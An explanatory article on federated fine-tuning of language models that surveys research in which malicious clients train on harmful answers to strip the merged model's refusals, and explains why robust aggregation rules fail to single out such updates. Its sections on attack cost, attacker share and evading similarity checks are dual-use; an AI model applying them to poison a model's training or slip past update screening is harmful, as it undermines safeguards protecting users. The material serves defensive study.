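# Server-side safety alignment in federated fine-tuning of language models under attack by malicious clients

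## How a language model is fine-tuned across many clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners, called clients, each train a copy of the model on their own machines and send back only the resulting changes to the model. A central server merges those changes into one shared model, the global model, and sends it out again. Federated fine-tuning does this with an existing large language model. Because the server never inspects the clients' data, a few malicious clients can make the global model stop refusing harmful requests. One response is server-side safety alignment, in which the server trains the global model further after merging, using safety data that it owns or generates.

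McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, where what people type and photograph is useful for training but often too private to upload. With language models, the clients may also be organisations that hold medical or financial text, each with too little to train a good model alone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), who present a software framework for federated training of language models in *OpenFedLLM*, give this shortage of data as the main reason for a client to join.

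### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients, often at random, and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client trains that model for a number of steps on its own data and returns the result. The server averages the results to produce the global model for the next round. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2025) proposes both an attack on such systems and a server-side repair. Its experiments simulated ten clients with 500 examples each. Three clients took part in each of the 100 rounds, and each trained for ten steps per round.

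The standard merging rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. It weights each client's model by the size of that client's dataset:

θ(new) = Σ pₖ θₖ, where pₖ = nₖ / Σ nⱼ

Here θₖ is the model weights that client k returns, nₖ is the number of examples it holds, and both sums run over the clients taking part in the round. If three clients hold 500, 300 and 200 examples, their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If they return 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for one particular weight, the merged value is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.23, whereas a plain average would be 0.30. Clients can also send differences from the global model instead of full weights. If the weight was 0.15 before the round, the three changes are −0.05, +0.05 and +0.45, and adding their weighted average of +0.08 again gives 0.23. When all datasets are the same size, as in the simulation with three clients per round, each client has a share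 of one third.

FedAvg relies on every client in a round starting from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition models on different data and averaged the weights of each pair. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it fitted the full training set better than either model alone.

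Client datasets are usually non-IID, meaning that their examples are not independent draws from one common distribution, so no single client's data represents the whole. The term covers quite different experiments. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, gave six clients medical exam questions and six others mathematics problems. Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, varied the length of instructions across clients but did not test differences in meaning.

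### Instruction tuning and adapters

A language model fresh from pre-training continues text; it does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning teaches it to, with pairs of an instruction and a good response. One pair in the *OpenFedLLM* paper has a question about the full name of ICML, an AI conference, and the response "International Conference on Machine Learning." During training the model predicts the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss for a pair is

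L = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the instruction and yⱼ the j-th token of the response. Minimising L makes the given response more probable. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is a wise one to give, so a client's choice of data settles what its copy of the model learns.

A full model runs to billions of weights, which is a lot to send back and forth a hundred times. The usual remedy is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the original weights and learning only a correction to them, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

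W = W₀ + BA

If the frozen matrix W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is a small number chosen in advance. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 32 means learning about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Together, these small matrices across the model form the LoRA adapter. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapter that Li and colleagues used on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, held 0.59% of the parameters.

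In federated fine-tuning, every client already has the frozen model, so only the adapter needs to be sent. Franklin measured the traffic for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, at 9,011,200 bytes per client in each direction. Sending all the weights at the same precision would take about 4.4 gigabytes. *OpenFedLLM* reported one to two hours of computing per client for 100 rounds on a single graphics card. Communication savings vary with the set-up. *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which federated LoRA needed 5% of the communication of full fine-tuning for similar accuracy. Some designs send less than a whole adapter. In *FedLoVA*, Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) adapt two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers but share only one with the server, which results in up to 7.8 times less traffic than existing methods.

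Adapters complicate the averaging. The correction to the model is the product BA, but the simplest federated scheme averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one client returns B = 1 and A = 1 while another returns B = 3 and A = 3. Their corrections are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but the separate averages are both 2, which multiply to 4. Franklin notes that this error grows as clients become more different. One existing method avoids it by freezing A from the beginning, so that clients train and send only B.

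### What the server can see

The server receives each client's updates but not the examples used to produce them. It therefore cannot check a client's dataset for harmful answers, and it has to rely on the client to report its number of examples, which sets that client's weight in the average.

Updates can still reveal private information. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe a next-word predictor that has at least one weight for every word in its vocabulary. Such a weight changes only if the word occurs in the client's text, so anyone reading the update can list the words the user has recently typed. Their remedy, secure aggregation, relies on the fact that FedAvg needs only sums. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say three clients hold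 the values 5, 7 and 9, and the pairs agree on 40, 15 and 22. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 15 = 60, the second 7 − 40 + 22 = −11, and the third 9 − 15 − 22 = −28. These numbers hide the original values but have the same sum, 21. The full protocol can also handle up to a third of the clients losing their connection midway. With about a thousand users and a million numbers per update, it raised the traffic by a factor of 1.73.

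Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but it does not check what the update contains, and the security argument of Bonawitz and colleagues assumes that all users follow the protocol honestly. A server that sees only the sum also cannot directly compare updates to find outliers. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) presents a framework that combines secure aggregation with rules that screen updates by the distances between them. This allows both privacy and screening but requires a more complex protocol. With or without secure aggregation, the server ends each round with the complete global model, which it can query or train further like any other model.

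### Normal, aligned and unaligned data

Ye and colleagues sort instruction-tuning examples into three types. Normal data pairs an ordinary instruction with a helpful answer. For example, a user asks how to convert 200 dollars to euros, and the answer explains exchange rates. Aligned data pairs a harmful instruction with a harmless answer. A user might ask how to get onto a neighbour's wireless network without permission, and the answer declines and suggests asking the neighbour. Unaligned data pairs a harmful instruction with an answer that complies and gives working directions. Ideally, every client holds only normal and aligned data.

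### Measuring safety and helpfulness

To test safety, researchers give the trained model harmful requests and judge its answers. The requests often come from AdvBench, a public 2023 benchmark of harmful instructions. The easiest way to judge the answers is to search each one for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The percentage of answers that contain such a phrase is the Rule score. Phrase matching misses harmful answers that apologize and then comply. It also counts a safe answer as unsafe if it redirects the user without using a listed phrase.

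MD-Judge is a language model that other researchers trained to classify request-answer pairs, and the MD-Judge score is the percentage of answers it labels safe. It considers the whole answer, but it also makes errors. In one simulation by Ye and colleagues, the clients trained on WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations, with no attacker present. The global model had a Rule score of 79.04 and an MD-Judge score of 43.27, so at least 35% of its answers must have contained a refusal phrase and still been labeled unsafe. Ye and colleagues report no human check of which score is more accurate, so a result that rests on Rule alone deserves some suspicion.

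The third safety measure is the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly a person would rate an answer. Higher scores are better, but no score marks the point at which an answer becomes safe, and the score also reflects other qualities that raters like. The WildChat model scored −1.63. A model whose clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real chatbot conversations, scored slightly worse at −1.72, although its MD-Judge score was almost 23 points higher.

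A model that refused every request would score perfectly on Rule and MD-Judge, because AdvBench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so helpfulness needs a separate test. MT-1 is the score for the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers a language model grades out of ten. The WildChat model scored 4.75 and the LMSYS-Chat model 4.19. MT-1 is a weak measure of performance in longer conversations or on the specialised task the clients are training the model for, and a model can keep a good MT-1 while refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

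Other studies report an attack success rate, where lower is safer. Li and colleagues define it as the share of answers to harmful prompts that an OpenAI model judges harmful, and they warn that these judgments are only approximate. In work on hidden triggers, the rate is instead the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's chosen output. The rate does not measure severity, so a vague answer counts the same as a detailed one. Subtracting it from 100 does not make it comparable to an MD-Judge score from another paper, because the judges differ.

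### Where a model's refusals come from

A model can learn to refuse harmful requests in the same way it learns any other response, through training on aligned data that makes a refusal the probable continuation. Before releasing a chat model, companies usually add a further stage of training on preferences. *OpenFedLLM* includes one version of this stage, direct preference optimisation, in which each instruction comes with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and training pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. Li and colleagues tested four released chat models, and all had attack success rates below 4% before any federated fine-tuning.

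A base model, which has only been pre-trained, lacks this preparation, but it can learn to refuse from its clients' data. Chat logs contain refusals that commercial chatbots gave to real users, and Ye and colleagues classify both LMSYS-Chat and WildChat as safety-aligned datasets. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with LMSYS-Chat clients and no attacker, it scored 82.88 on Rule and 66.15 on MD-Judge. They do not report the base model's scores before training, so the size of the gain is unknown. In a second run without an attack, half of each client's examples came from a programming dataset, and the scores were only 60.00 and 42.12, which suggests that training on less chat data led to fewer refusals.

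Interpreting experiments on attacks requires knowing whether fine-tuning started from a base model or a chat model. An attacker on a base model interferes with refusals that honest clients are teaching it at the same time, whereas an attacker on a chat model weakens refusals that the developer built in. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety alignment drift" for any marked departure from a model's original safety policy after further training, whether the model now answers harmful requests or refuses benign ones. The paper's tests on instruction-tuned models showed that even purely benign examples can compromise safety alignment. A lower safety score after federated fine-tuning therefore does not prove that an attack took place, and an experiment on malicious clients needs a matching run without them.

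## What malicious clients do to the merged model

A malicious client joins federated fine-tuning like any other client but trains its copy of the model on unaligned data, so that the global model learns to answer harmful requests. Two research groups described this attack in 2024, one in June and the other in November, under largely the same assumptions.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

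The attacker wants the global model to comply with harmful requests but still behave normally on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues point out that if accuracy on the clients' task holds up, a server that checks the model with standard validation data will not detect the attack.

To do this, the attacker needs little more than control of its own client's training data. In Li and colleagues' threat model, a malicious client runs the same local training as the other clients, communicates on the same schedule and cannot change the frozen base model. Ye and colleagues state only that the attacker can train on any dataset, but in their experiments the malicious clients also train in the standard way. The attacker needs a source of harmful answers, such as a public dataset or a language model that will generate them, but it does not need to know what data the other clients hold or how the server merges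 their updates.

Li and colleagues also assume that the server and most clients are honest. Any later repair depends on the server's honesty. In *SafeLM* (2026), by contrast, the server follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct private data from the updates, and at most a fifth of the clients are malicious. With ten clients, that means at most two attackers, one fewer than in the main experiments of Ye and colleagues.

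Malicious clients can outnumber honest ones in a round even when most clients overall are honest. Suppose three of ten clients are malicious and the server draws three at random each round. The chance of drawing no malicious clients is 35/120, or 29%. The chance of drawing exactly one is 52.5%, two is 17.5%, and all three is just under 1%. Over 100 rounds, malicious clients would be expected to outnumber honest ones about 18 times.

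Data poisoning means changing the training data and then training as instructed, while model poisoning means altering the update itself before sending it. Both 2024 papers study only data poisoning. Their threat models also exclude clients that overstate their number of examples to gain weight in the average, because doing so would break the protocol. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) covers both kinds of poisoning, but its attackers try to make the model refuse a chosen topic. A client that can tamper with its update can also do everything a data poisoner can, so a malicious client could do at least as much damage as data poisoning does.

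### The price of harmful data

Harmful training data is easy to get. Some of the large datasets published for making models safer contain answers a safe model should avoid. BeaverTails, for example, is a collection of question-answer pairs that people labelled as safe or unsafe, and anyone can select the unsafe ones. Attackers can also have an off-the-shelf language model write both the requests and the answers. Ye and colleagues tried three models as generators, and the data from each sharply lowered the global model's MD-Judge score.

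A small amount of harmful data can be enough to compromise a model when nobody else contributes to the training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 was compromised by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20 through OpenAI's service. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful pairs, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after five passes through the data. In a federation, by contrast, the server averages the attacker's update with those of honest clients, which might be expected to dilute its effect.

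### Why averaging does not cancel the harm

When clients fine-tune a language model together, the honest ones do little to counter an attacker's influence on how the model handles harmful requests, because they mostly train on ordinary instructions and few of their examples concern such requests. In some other kinds of federated learning, honest clients do outweigh attackers. For example, if a malicious client swaps the labels while a model is learning to tell cats from dogs, the honest clients' correctly labeled pictures directly counteract the swapped ones.

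A simplified calculation shows the consequence. Let a malicious client's training raise the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests by m in one round, and let an honest client's training lower it by h. If malicious clients carry a share p of the weight in the average, the change in the global model is

change = p·m − (1 − p)·h

If h is zero and p is 0.3, averaging slows the attack to 30% of full speed but does not reverse it. Each round starts from the previous merged model, so the changes add up. To hold the model steady, each honest client would have to push back with h = 0.3m/0.7, about 43% as hard as each malicious client pushes.

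Li and colleagues tested what happens after the attackers leave. Nine honest clients trained three models on medical exam questions, and three malicious clients joined them for about the first five rounds. By then, attack success had reached up to 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests. The honest clients then continued alone for several rounds, and the rates did not change significantly. In the formula, h was close to zero for medical questions.

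Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a single location, on harmless data only. After 20 passes through the data, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 14.5% with mathematics problems and to 45.0% with database code. They also found that examples of useful tasks and examples of safe refusals often move the model's weights in conflicting directions. Honest clients who train on such tasks may therefore add slightly to the attacker's effect.

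Clients who train on chat logs do have some refusals in their data, so for them h is above zero. It should also grow during an attack, because a refusal to which the model assigns low probability produces a larger loss and a stronger correction, while the attacker has less left to teach. Safety should then fall and level off. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on four safety topics in turn, for 100 rounds each, with three malicious clients out of ten. Their results fit this pattern. On the first topic, the MD-Judge score was 41.26 after 100 rounds, then 41.72, 33.57 and 40.33 after 200, 300 and 400 rounds. The results include no run without attackers, so they show that the score did not keep falling, but not how much the attack reduced safety.

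Honest clients may also hold harmful material. *FedDetox* (2026) gives the examples of a developer debugging vulnerable code and a user discussing a sensitive political subject, and calls the effect unintended data poisoning. Where it occurs, honest clients as well as attackers push the model towards complying with harmful requests.

### Attacks on a model that is learning to refuse

The main experiments of Ye and colleagues used seven honest clients and three malicious ones. The honest clients held conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients held either unsafe pairs from BeaverTails or pairs generated by a Mistral model. All ten clients trained the base version of Llama 2, so any refusals had to come from the honest clients.

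| Honest data | Malicious data | Rule | MD-Judge | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | none | 82.88 | 66.15 | 4.19 |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81 | 25.96 | 4.14 |
| LMSYS-Chat | generated | 43.27 | 11.35 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | none | 79.04 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| WildChat | generated | 30.58 | 5.78 | 4.40 |

The generated data did more damage than BeaverTails in both cases, although it required no human labelling. Helpfulness fell very little with LMSYS-Chat and by at most 0.35 points with WildChat, so a server that monitored only MT-1 would have detected little sign of the attack. Under attack, the Rule scores stayed well above the MD-Judge scores because phrase matching also counts answers that apologise and then comply as safe.

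The attack also worked in other settings. With 30% of clients still malicious, the MD-Judge score fell from 55.96 to 11.35 in a federation of 50 clients and from 54.62 to 9.42 in one of 100. When half of each honest client's data was programming exercises, the MD-Judge score fell from 42.12 to 7.50. With Mistral-7B as the base model instead, the Rule score fell from 89.81 to 45.77.

The abstract of the paper puts the damage at 70%, which makes sense as a rough relative loss on MD-Judge. The four attacks in the table above cause relative losses of 61% to 87% on MD-Judge, but only 40% to 61% on Rule. None of the tables contains a drop of 70 percentage points. The largest is 54.80 points, when MD-Judge falls from 66.15 to 11.35, a relative loss of 83%. The abstract calls its figures for defences "absolute" improvements but does not label this one. Ye and colleagues gave the same figure alongside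 the same main results in their 2024 preprint, so it is not left over from earlier data.

### Attacks on models that already refuse

Li and colleagues attacked four chat models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They simulated 15 clients, with zero, one or five of them malicious, and all 15 took part in every round. The honest clients trained on medical exam questions or mathematics problems, and the malicious ones trained on unsafe question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. The attack success rate began below 4% and, with LoRA, exceeded 70% by the twentieth round in most cases.

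They also tried two methods that train far fewer parameters than LoRA. One learns factors that scale the model's internal signals, and the other adjusts only its normalisation layers. Attack success with these methods was typically between 40% and 60%. Neither is a simple solution for a federation, because both sometimes lowered accuracy in the medical task, whereas LoRA improved it for all four models.

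The clearest figures come from Phi-3.5-Mini, which Li and colleagues trained using LoRA with 12 honest and 3 malicious clients. The server merged the updates by plain averaging. Before training, the model's attack success rate on AdvBench was 1.3%. When the honest clients all held medical questions, the rate rose to 83.5%, while accuracy on those questions improved from 56.9% to 64.5%. With mathematics clients, the rate rose to 49.5% and accuracy on mathematics improved from 80.0% to 83.5%. With a mixture of both, the rate rose to 77.5%. In each case the model improved at its task but lost much or most of its safety, so the improvement disguised the attack, as in the threat model. The damage done by the same attackers also varied widely with what the honest clients were learning, which Li and colleagues do not explain.

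The harm appeared sooner than one might expect from the experiments of Ye and colleagues, which ran for 100 rounds. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues had each client take five times as many training steps per round, at a learning rate 20 times as high.

### How few attackers are enough

Ye and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40% but reported only the Rule score for these runs. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the design with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and shares of up to 50%. The table compares the two studies when both used WildChat for honest clients and BeaverTails for malicious ones.

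| Malicious clients | Llama 2, Rule | Llama 3.1, Rule | Llama 3.1, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.04 | 84.81 | 53.85 |
| 10% | 54.81 | not reported | not reported |
| 20% | 36.15 | 52.50 | 10.58 |
| 30% | 38.65 | 49.42 | 7.88 |
| 40% | 34.04 | 42.88 | 6.54 |
| 50% | not reported | 37.88 | 5.00 |

Most of the damage comes from the first few attackers. With Llama 2, one malicious client in ten lowered the Rule score by 24 points, although the server would have picked that client in only about 30 of the 100 rounds. Two lowered it by 43 points, and four by only two more. In the LMSYS-Chat version of the experiment by Tao and colleagues, two malicious clients in ten, with a fifth of the weight in the average, lowered the MD-Judge safety score by nearly three-quarters, from 75.77 to 20.77. Tao and colleagues saw a consistent trend with Qwen2.5-7B.

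The Llama 2 score is slightly better with 30% malicious clients than with 20%, which is more likely to be chance than a real effect. Tao and colleagues list results without attackers separately for each malicious dataset. The choice of malicious dataset cannot affect these results, so the differences between them give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. For WildChat, the two results differ by 2.5 points on Rule and 1.2 on MD-Judge. The drop at 30% is well beyond that range, but small differences between neighbouring rows are not worth interpreting.

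In these comparisons, each added attacker replaces an honest client. The run with no attackers has ten clients who supply refusals and the run with 20% malicious clients has eight, so some of the lost safety must come from the missing refusals rather than the harmful data. A run with eight honest clients and no attackers would separate the two effects, but neither paper includes one. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful data matters more, since their honest clients had only medical or mathematics questions and so had few refusals to lose.

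### From simulated federations to real ones

The researchers simulated all of these federations, playing the server, the honest clients and the attackers themselves. Ye and colleagues ran theirs on a single consumer graphics card. None of the researchers attacked a federation in real use or documented such an attack by someone else.

The simulated attackers had some advantages that real ones might lack, such as starting out inside the federation. Ye and colleagues argue that the attack needs so few resources that it could be widely used in the real world, and their evidence supports this for the data. They did not measure what it takes to get malicious clients into a federation, which must depend on who may join. An attacker would need two hospitals to control a fifth of a ten-hospital consortium, but 2,000 devices to control a fifth of a network of 10,000 phones. The simulated honest clients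 also held public datasets, and every client in the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues held the same number of examples. In a real federation, FedAvg would give less weight to a malicious client that held fewer examples than the honest ones.

The closest evidence from a deployed service is the GPT-3.5 result that Zhang and colleagues cite. One customer supplied all the training data in that case, so no data from honest clients diluted it.

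## Why comparing client updates often fails to find the attackers

The server could try to stop malicious clients before their updates reach the global model. It cannot read their data, but unless it uses secure aggregation, it receives each client's update separately and can compare the updates. Robust aggregation rules use such comparisons to exclude or down-weight suspicious updates when merging. Ye and colleagues tried six of these rules against their attack, and none recovered more than about a seventh of the lost MD-Judge score. The malicious updates were too similar to honest ones, at least by the general measures of distance and direction that these rules use.

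### The attacks these rules were built for

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single client can dictate the result of any weighted average if it can send any values it likes. Suppose two honest clients return 0.1 and 0.2 for one model weight. An attacker who knows these values can make the average 5 by sending 14.7, because (0.1 + 0.2 + 14.7)/3 = 5. Computer scientists call a participant that may behave in any way "Byzantine", and the early rules for combining updates were meant to withstand such participants.

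The malicious clients in the safety attack send nothing as conspicuous as a value of 14.7 beside 0.1 and 0.2. They train in the standard way, for the same number of steps as the other clients, so their updates should be of ordinary size.

### How the six rules work

The median and the trimmed mean treat each model weight separately. The median takes the middle one of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five clients return 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 9, the plain average is 2.06, the median is 0.3, and the trimmed mean with one value dropped at each end is 0.4. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both methods.

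Both rules work only if attackers are a minority, and the guarantees of Yin and colleagues also assume that all clients draw their data from one distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning. Small errors in each weight can also add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, under weaker assumptions about the data, the error of either rule can be √d times the best achievable error, where d is the number of weights. For an adapter with 3.41 million weights, that factor is about 1,850.

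Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates and keeps just one. The server decides in advance how many attackers, f, to expect among n clients. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, and it keeps the update with the lowest total. The idea, as described in *Cronus* (2019), is that benign updates lie close to each other. The proof requires that honest updates be independent draws from one distribution and that 2f + 2 be less than n. It also requires honest updates to agree closely. With ten clients and three attackers, the typical distance of an honest update from the true average must be less than about 11% of that average's length.

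Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, keeps several updates instead of one. Practitioners often preferred it to Krum, although nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

DnC uses singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the updates differ most. It then removes a preset number of clients whose updates lie farthest out along that direction. This works if the largest difference among the updates is between those of attackers and those of honest clients.

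FoolsGold treats similarity between updates, rather than distance, as a sign of attack. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it for an attacker who joins under many false identities. Those identities share one goal, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients. FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are repeatedly similar. It measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The server does not have to guess the number of attackers, but honest clients must be more varied than malicious ones. Fung and colleagues also assume that some honest clients hold data that opposes the attacker's goal. If the honest clients hold only medical questions, none of their data opposes an attacker who trains the model to comply with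 harmful requests.

Residual comes from *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2019). For each weight of the model, the server sorts the clients' values and fits a straight line through them, using medians so that a few extreme values cannot tilt it. The server gives values more confidence the closer they are to the line, and replaces the values with the lowest confidence with the line's own value. It then adds up each client's confidence over all the weights, counting most heavily those where confidence varies most between clients, and uses the totals to set each client's share of the average. An attacker therefore loses influence only if its values for individual weights stand out from the other clients' values.

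Several of these rules work well against attacks that directly oppose the honest clients. Fu and colleagues trained a model to tell positive book reviews from negative ones while four of ten clients swapped all their labels. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 9.78%, from 91.81% without attackers. Under the same attack, accuracy was 91.17% with the median and 91.38% with Residual. With FoolsGold, it was about 50% whether or not there were attackers. On a ten-category image dataset where the honest clients had fairly similar data, FoolsGold's accuracy was 9.70% even without attackers, which is no better than guessing.

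### Why a malicious update can look ordinary

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of client teaches the model. Clients that swap labels push the model in the opposite direction from honest ones. In the safety attack, an honest client might pair a question about making a sandwich with step-by-step instructions, while a malicious client pairs a dangerous request with an equally detailed answer. Both teach the model to answer at length without refusing, so their updates should point in similar directions. The argument fits best when honest clients train on ordinary instructions, because any refusals in their chat logs would oppose the attacker's training.

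A toy example, with numbers chosen purely for illustration, shows how this can defeat a comparison of updates. Let each update consist of three numbers: how far it moves the model towards detailed answers, towards complying with harmful requests, and towards one topic rather than another. Two honest clients with different topics send (1, 0, 0.4) and (1, 0, −0.4). A malicious client sends (1, 0.4, 0). The cosine similarity of two updates is

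cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between the two honest clients' updates is (1 − 0.16)/1.16 = 0.72. Between the malicious update and either honest one, it is 1/1.16 = 0.86, so the malicious update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other.

In this example, a rule that picks the most central update picks the malicious one, because its squared distances to the other two updates add up to 0.64, against 0.96 for each honest update. With three clients and f = 0, Krum scores each update only by the distance to its nearest neighbour. That distance is the same for all three, so Krum breaks the tie by taking the client with the smallest identifier. FoolsGold does not single out the attacker either, because every client's highest similarity to another is 0.86.

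DnC does worse because it removes an honest client. The updates differ most in topic, with the honest clients at opposite ends and the attacker in the middle. Removing the honest client raises the harmful component of the average from 0.13 to 0.20.

The median removes the malicious value, since the middle value of 0, 0 and 0.4 is 0. But this works only because the honest clients agree exactly on the second number. If theirs were 0.5 and −0.5, the malicious 0.4 would be the middle value and pass unchanged. In a real adapter, honest clients differ somewhat on every weight, so small malicious shifts can easily fall within the range of honest values.

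A classifier could separate the clients by flagging any update whose second number is above 0.2. But it would first have to learn from labelled examples that the second number is the harmful one, because the three updates alone don't show this.

Ye and colleagues compared real updates from six honest and four malicious clients. Two honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, two on WildChat and two on the instruction dataset Dromedary-verbose. Two malicious clients trained on BeaverTails and two on the generated harmful data. At round 100, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of updates and found no distinct clusters. Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero, and FoolsGold, DnC and Residual also failed to identify the malicious clients.

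The map is weaker evidence than it may seem. If it has no clusters, then even two clients with the same dataset did not stand out as a pair, which suggests that the measure is not sensitive enough to detect differences in data generally. The learning rate also fell during training, so by round 100 the updates were probably small and noisy. A map from an early round might have shown more.

### Results for the six rules

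The table gives the Rule score and then the MD-Judge score for the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, in which three of the ten clients are malicious. Each column heading names the honest data and then the malicious data.

| Merging rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 82.88 / 66.15 | 79.04 / 43.27 | 82.88 / 66.15 | 79.04 / 43.27 |
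| FedAvg | 49.81 / 25.96 | 38.65 / 12.31 | 43.27 / 11.35 | 30.58 / 5.78 |
| Median | 48.65 / 23.85 | 41.35 / 10.58 | 48.27 / 13.65 | 40.00 / 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.96 / 26.35 | 41.35 / 14.04 | 41.92 / 9.62 | 31.92 / 5.96 |
| Krum | 55.38 / 27.88 | 40.00 / 9.42 | 50.38 / 16.73 | 39.04 / 7.89 |
| DnC | 55.96 / 25.38 | 41.15 / 7.12 | 49.04 / 12.12 | 45.58 / 9.04 |
| FoolsGold | 46.92 / 25.00 | 37.50 / 10.96 | 41.54 / 12.12 | 30.78 / 6.35 |
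| Residual | 47.50 / 23.65 | 37.50 / 10.77 | 44.23 / 10.19 | 31.54 / 6.15 |

The benefit of existing defences is no more than 4% according to the paper's abstract, but the tables show larger gains. DnC added 15 points to the Rule score with WildChat and generated data. When only 20% of the clients were malicious, DnC added almost 21 points and Krum almost 17. Even on MD-Judge, Krum gained 5.38 points in one of the main settings, and DnC gained 5.77 in a federation of 100 clients.

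The broader conclusion still holds on MD-Judge. In the 100-client federation, DnC scored 15.19, compared with 54.62 without an attack. DnC gained 15 points on Rule but only 3.26 on MD-Judge, so MD-Judge must still have classified many of the extra answers containing a refusal phrase as harmful.

Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. When a server merges three updates of equal weight, a trimmed mean equals either the plain average (FedAvg), if it drops nothing, or the median, if it drops one value at each end. Its scores should therefore match those of FedAvg or the median, apart from random variation. They lie within 4 points of FedAvg's, which gives a rough idea of how much the Rule score varies between runs.

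The rules did little harm when there was no attack. With ten honest WildChat clients, the rules' MD-Judge scores ranged from 40.00 to 46.15, compared with 43.27 for FedAvg.

### When attackers are the majority in a round

Most of these rules rely on an honest majority among the updates that the server compares, and random sampling can select mostly malicious clients. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server samples three, attackers form the majority in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18.3%. If two clients in the toy example sent the malicious update, the median of the second number would be 0.4, and the rule would discard the honest value.

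Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers and n is the number of clients in a round. Tolerating one attacker therefore takes at least five clients, so the guarantee does not cover one attacker among three. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a guarantee for a slightly altered version of Krum that allows any number of attackers below half. That includes one out of three, but it still does not cover the 22 draws.

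Ye and colleagues also varied the number of attackers, using WildChat and BeaverTails. The table lists their Rule scores next to the calculated chance of a malicious majority.

| Malicious clients | Draws with a malicious majority | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 54.81 | 47.69 | 47.88 |
| 20% | 6.7% | 36.15 | 53.08 | 56.73 |
| 30% | 18.3% | 38.65 | 40.00 | 41.15 |
| 40% | 33.3% | 34.04 | 36.92 | 34.23 |

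Both rules helped far less when 30% or 40% of clients were malicious than at 20%, which fits the greater chance of sampling a malicious majority. But both rules also scored about 7 points below plain averaging with one attacker in ten, where a malicious majority is impossible, so sampling explains at most part of the pattern. A server could avoid malicious majorities by merging updates from more clients at a time, but this would not make the updates easier to tell apart.

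### When the rules work

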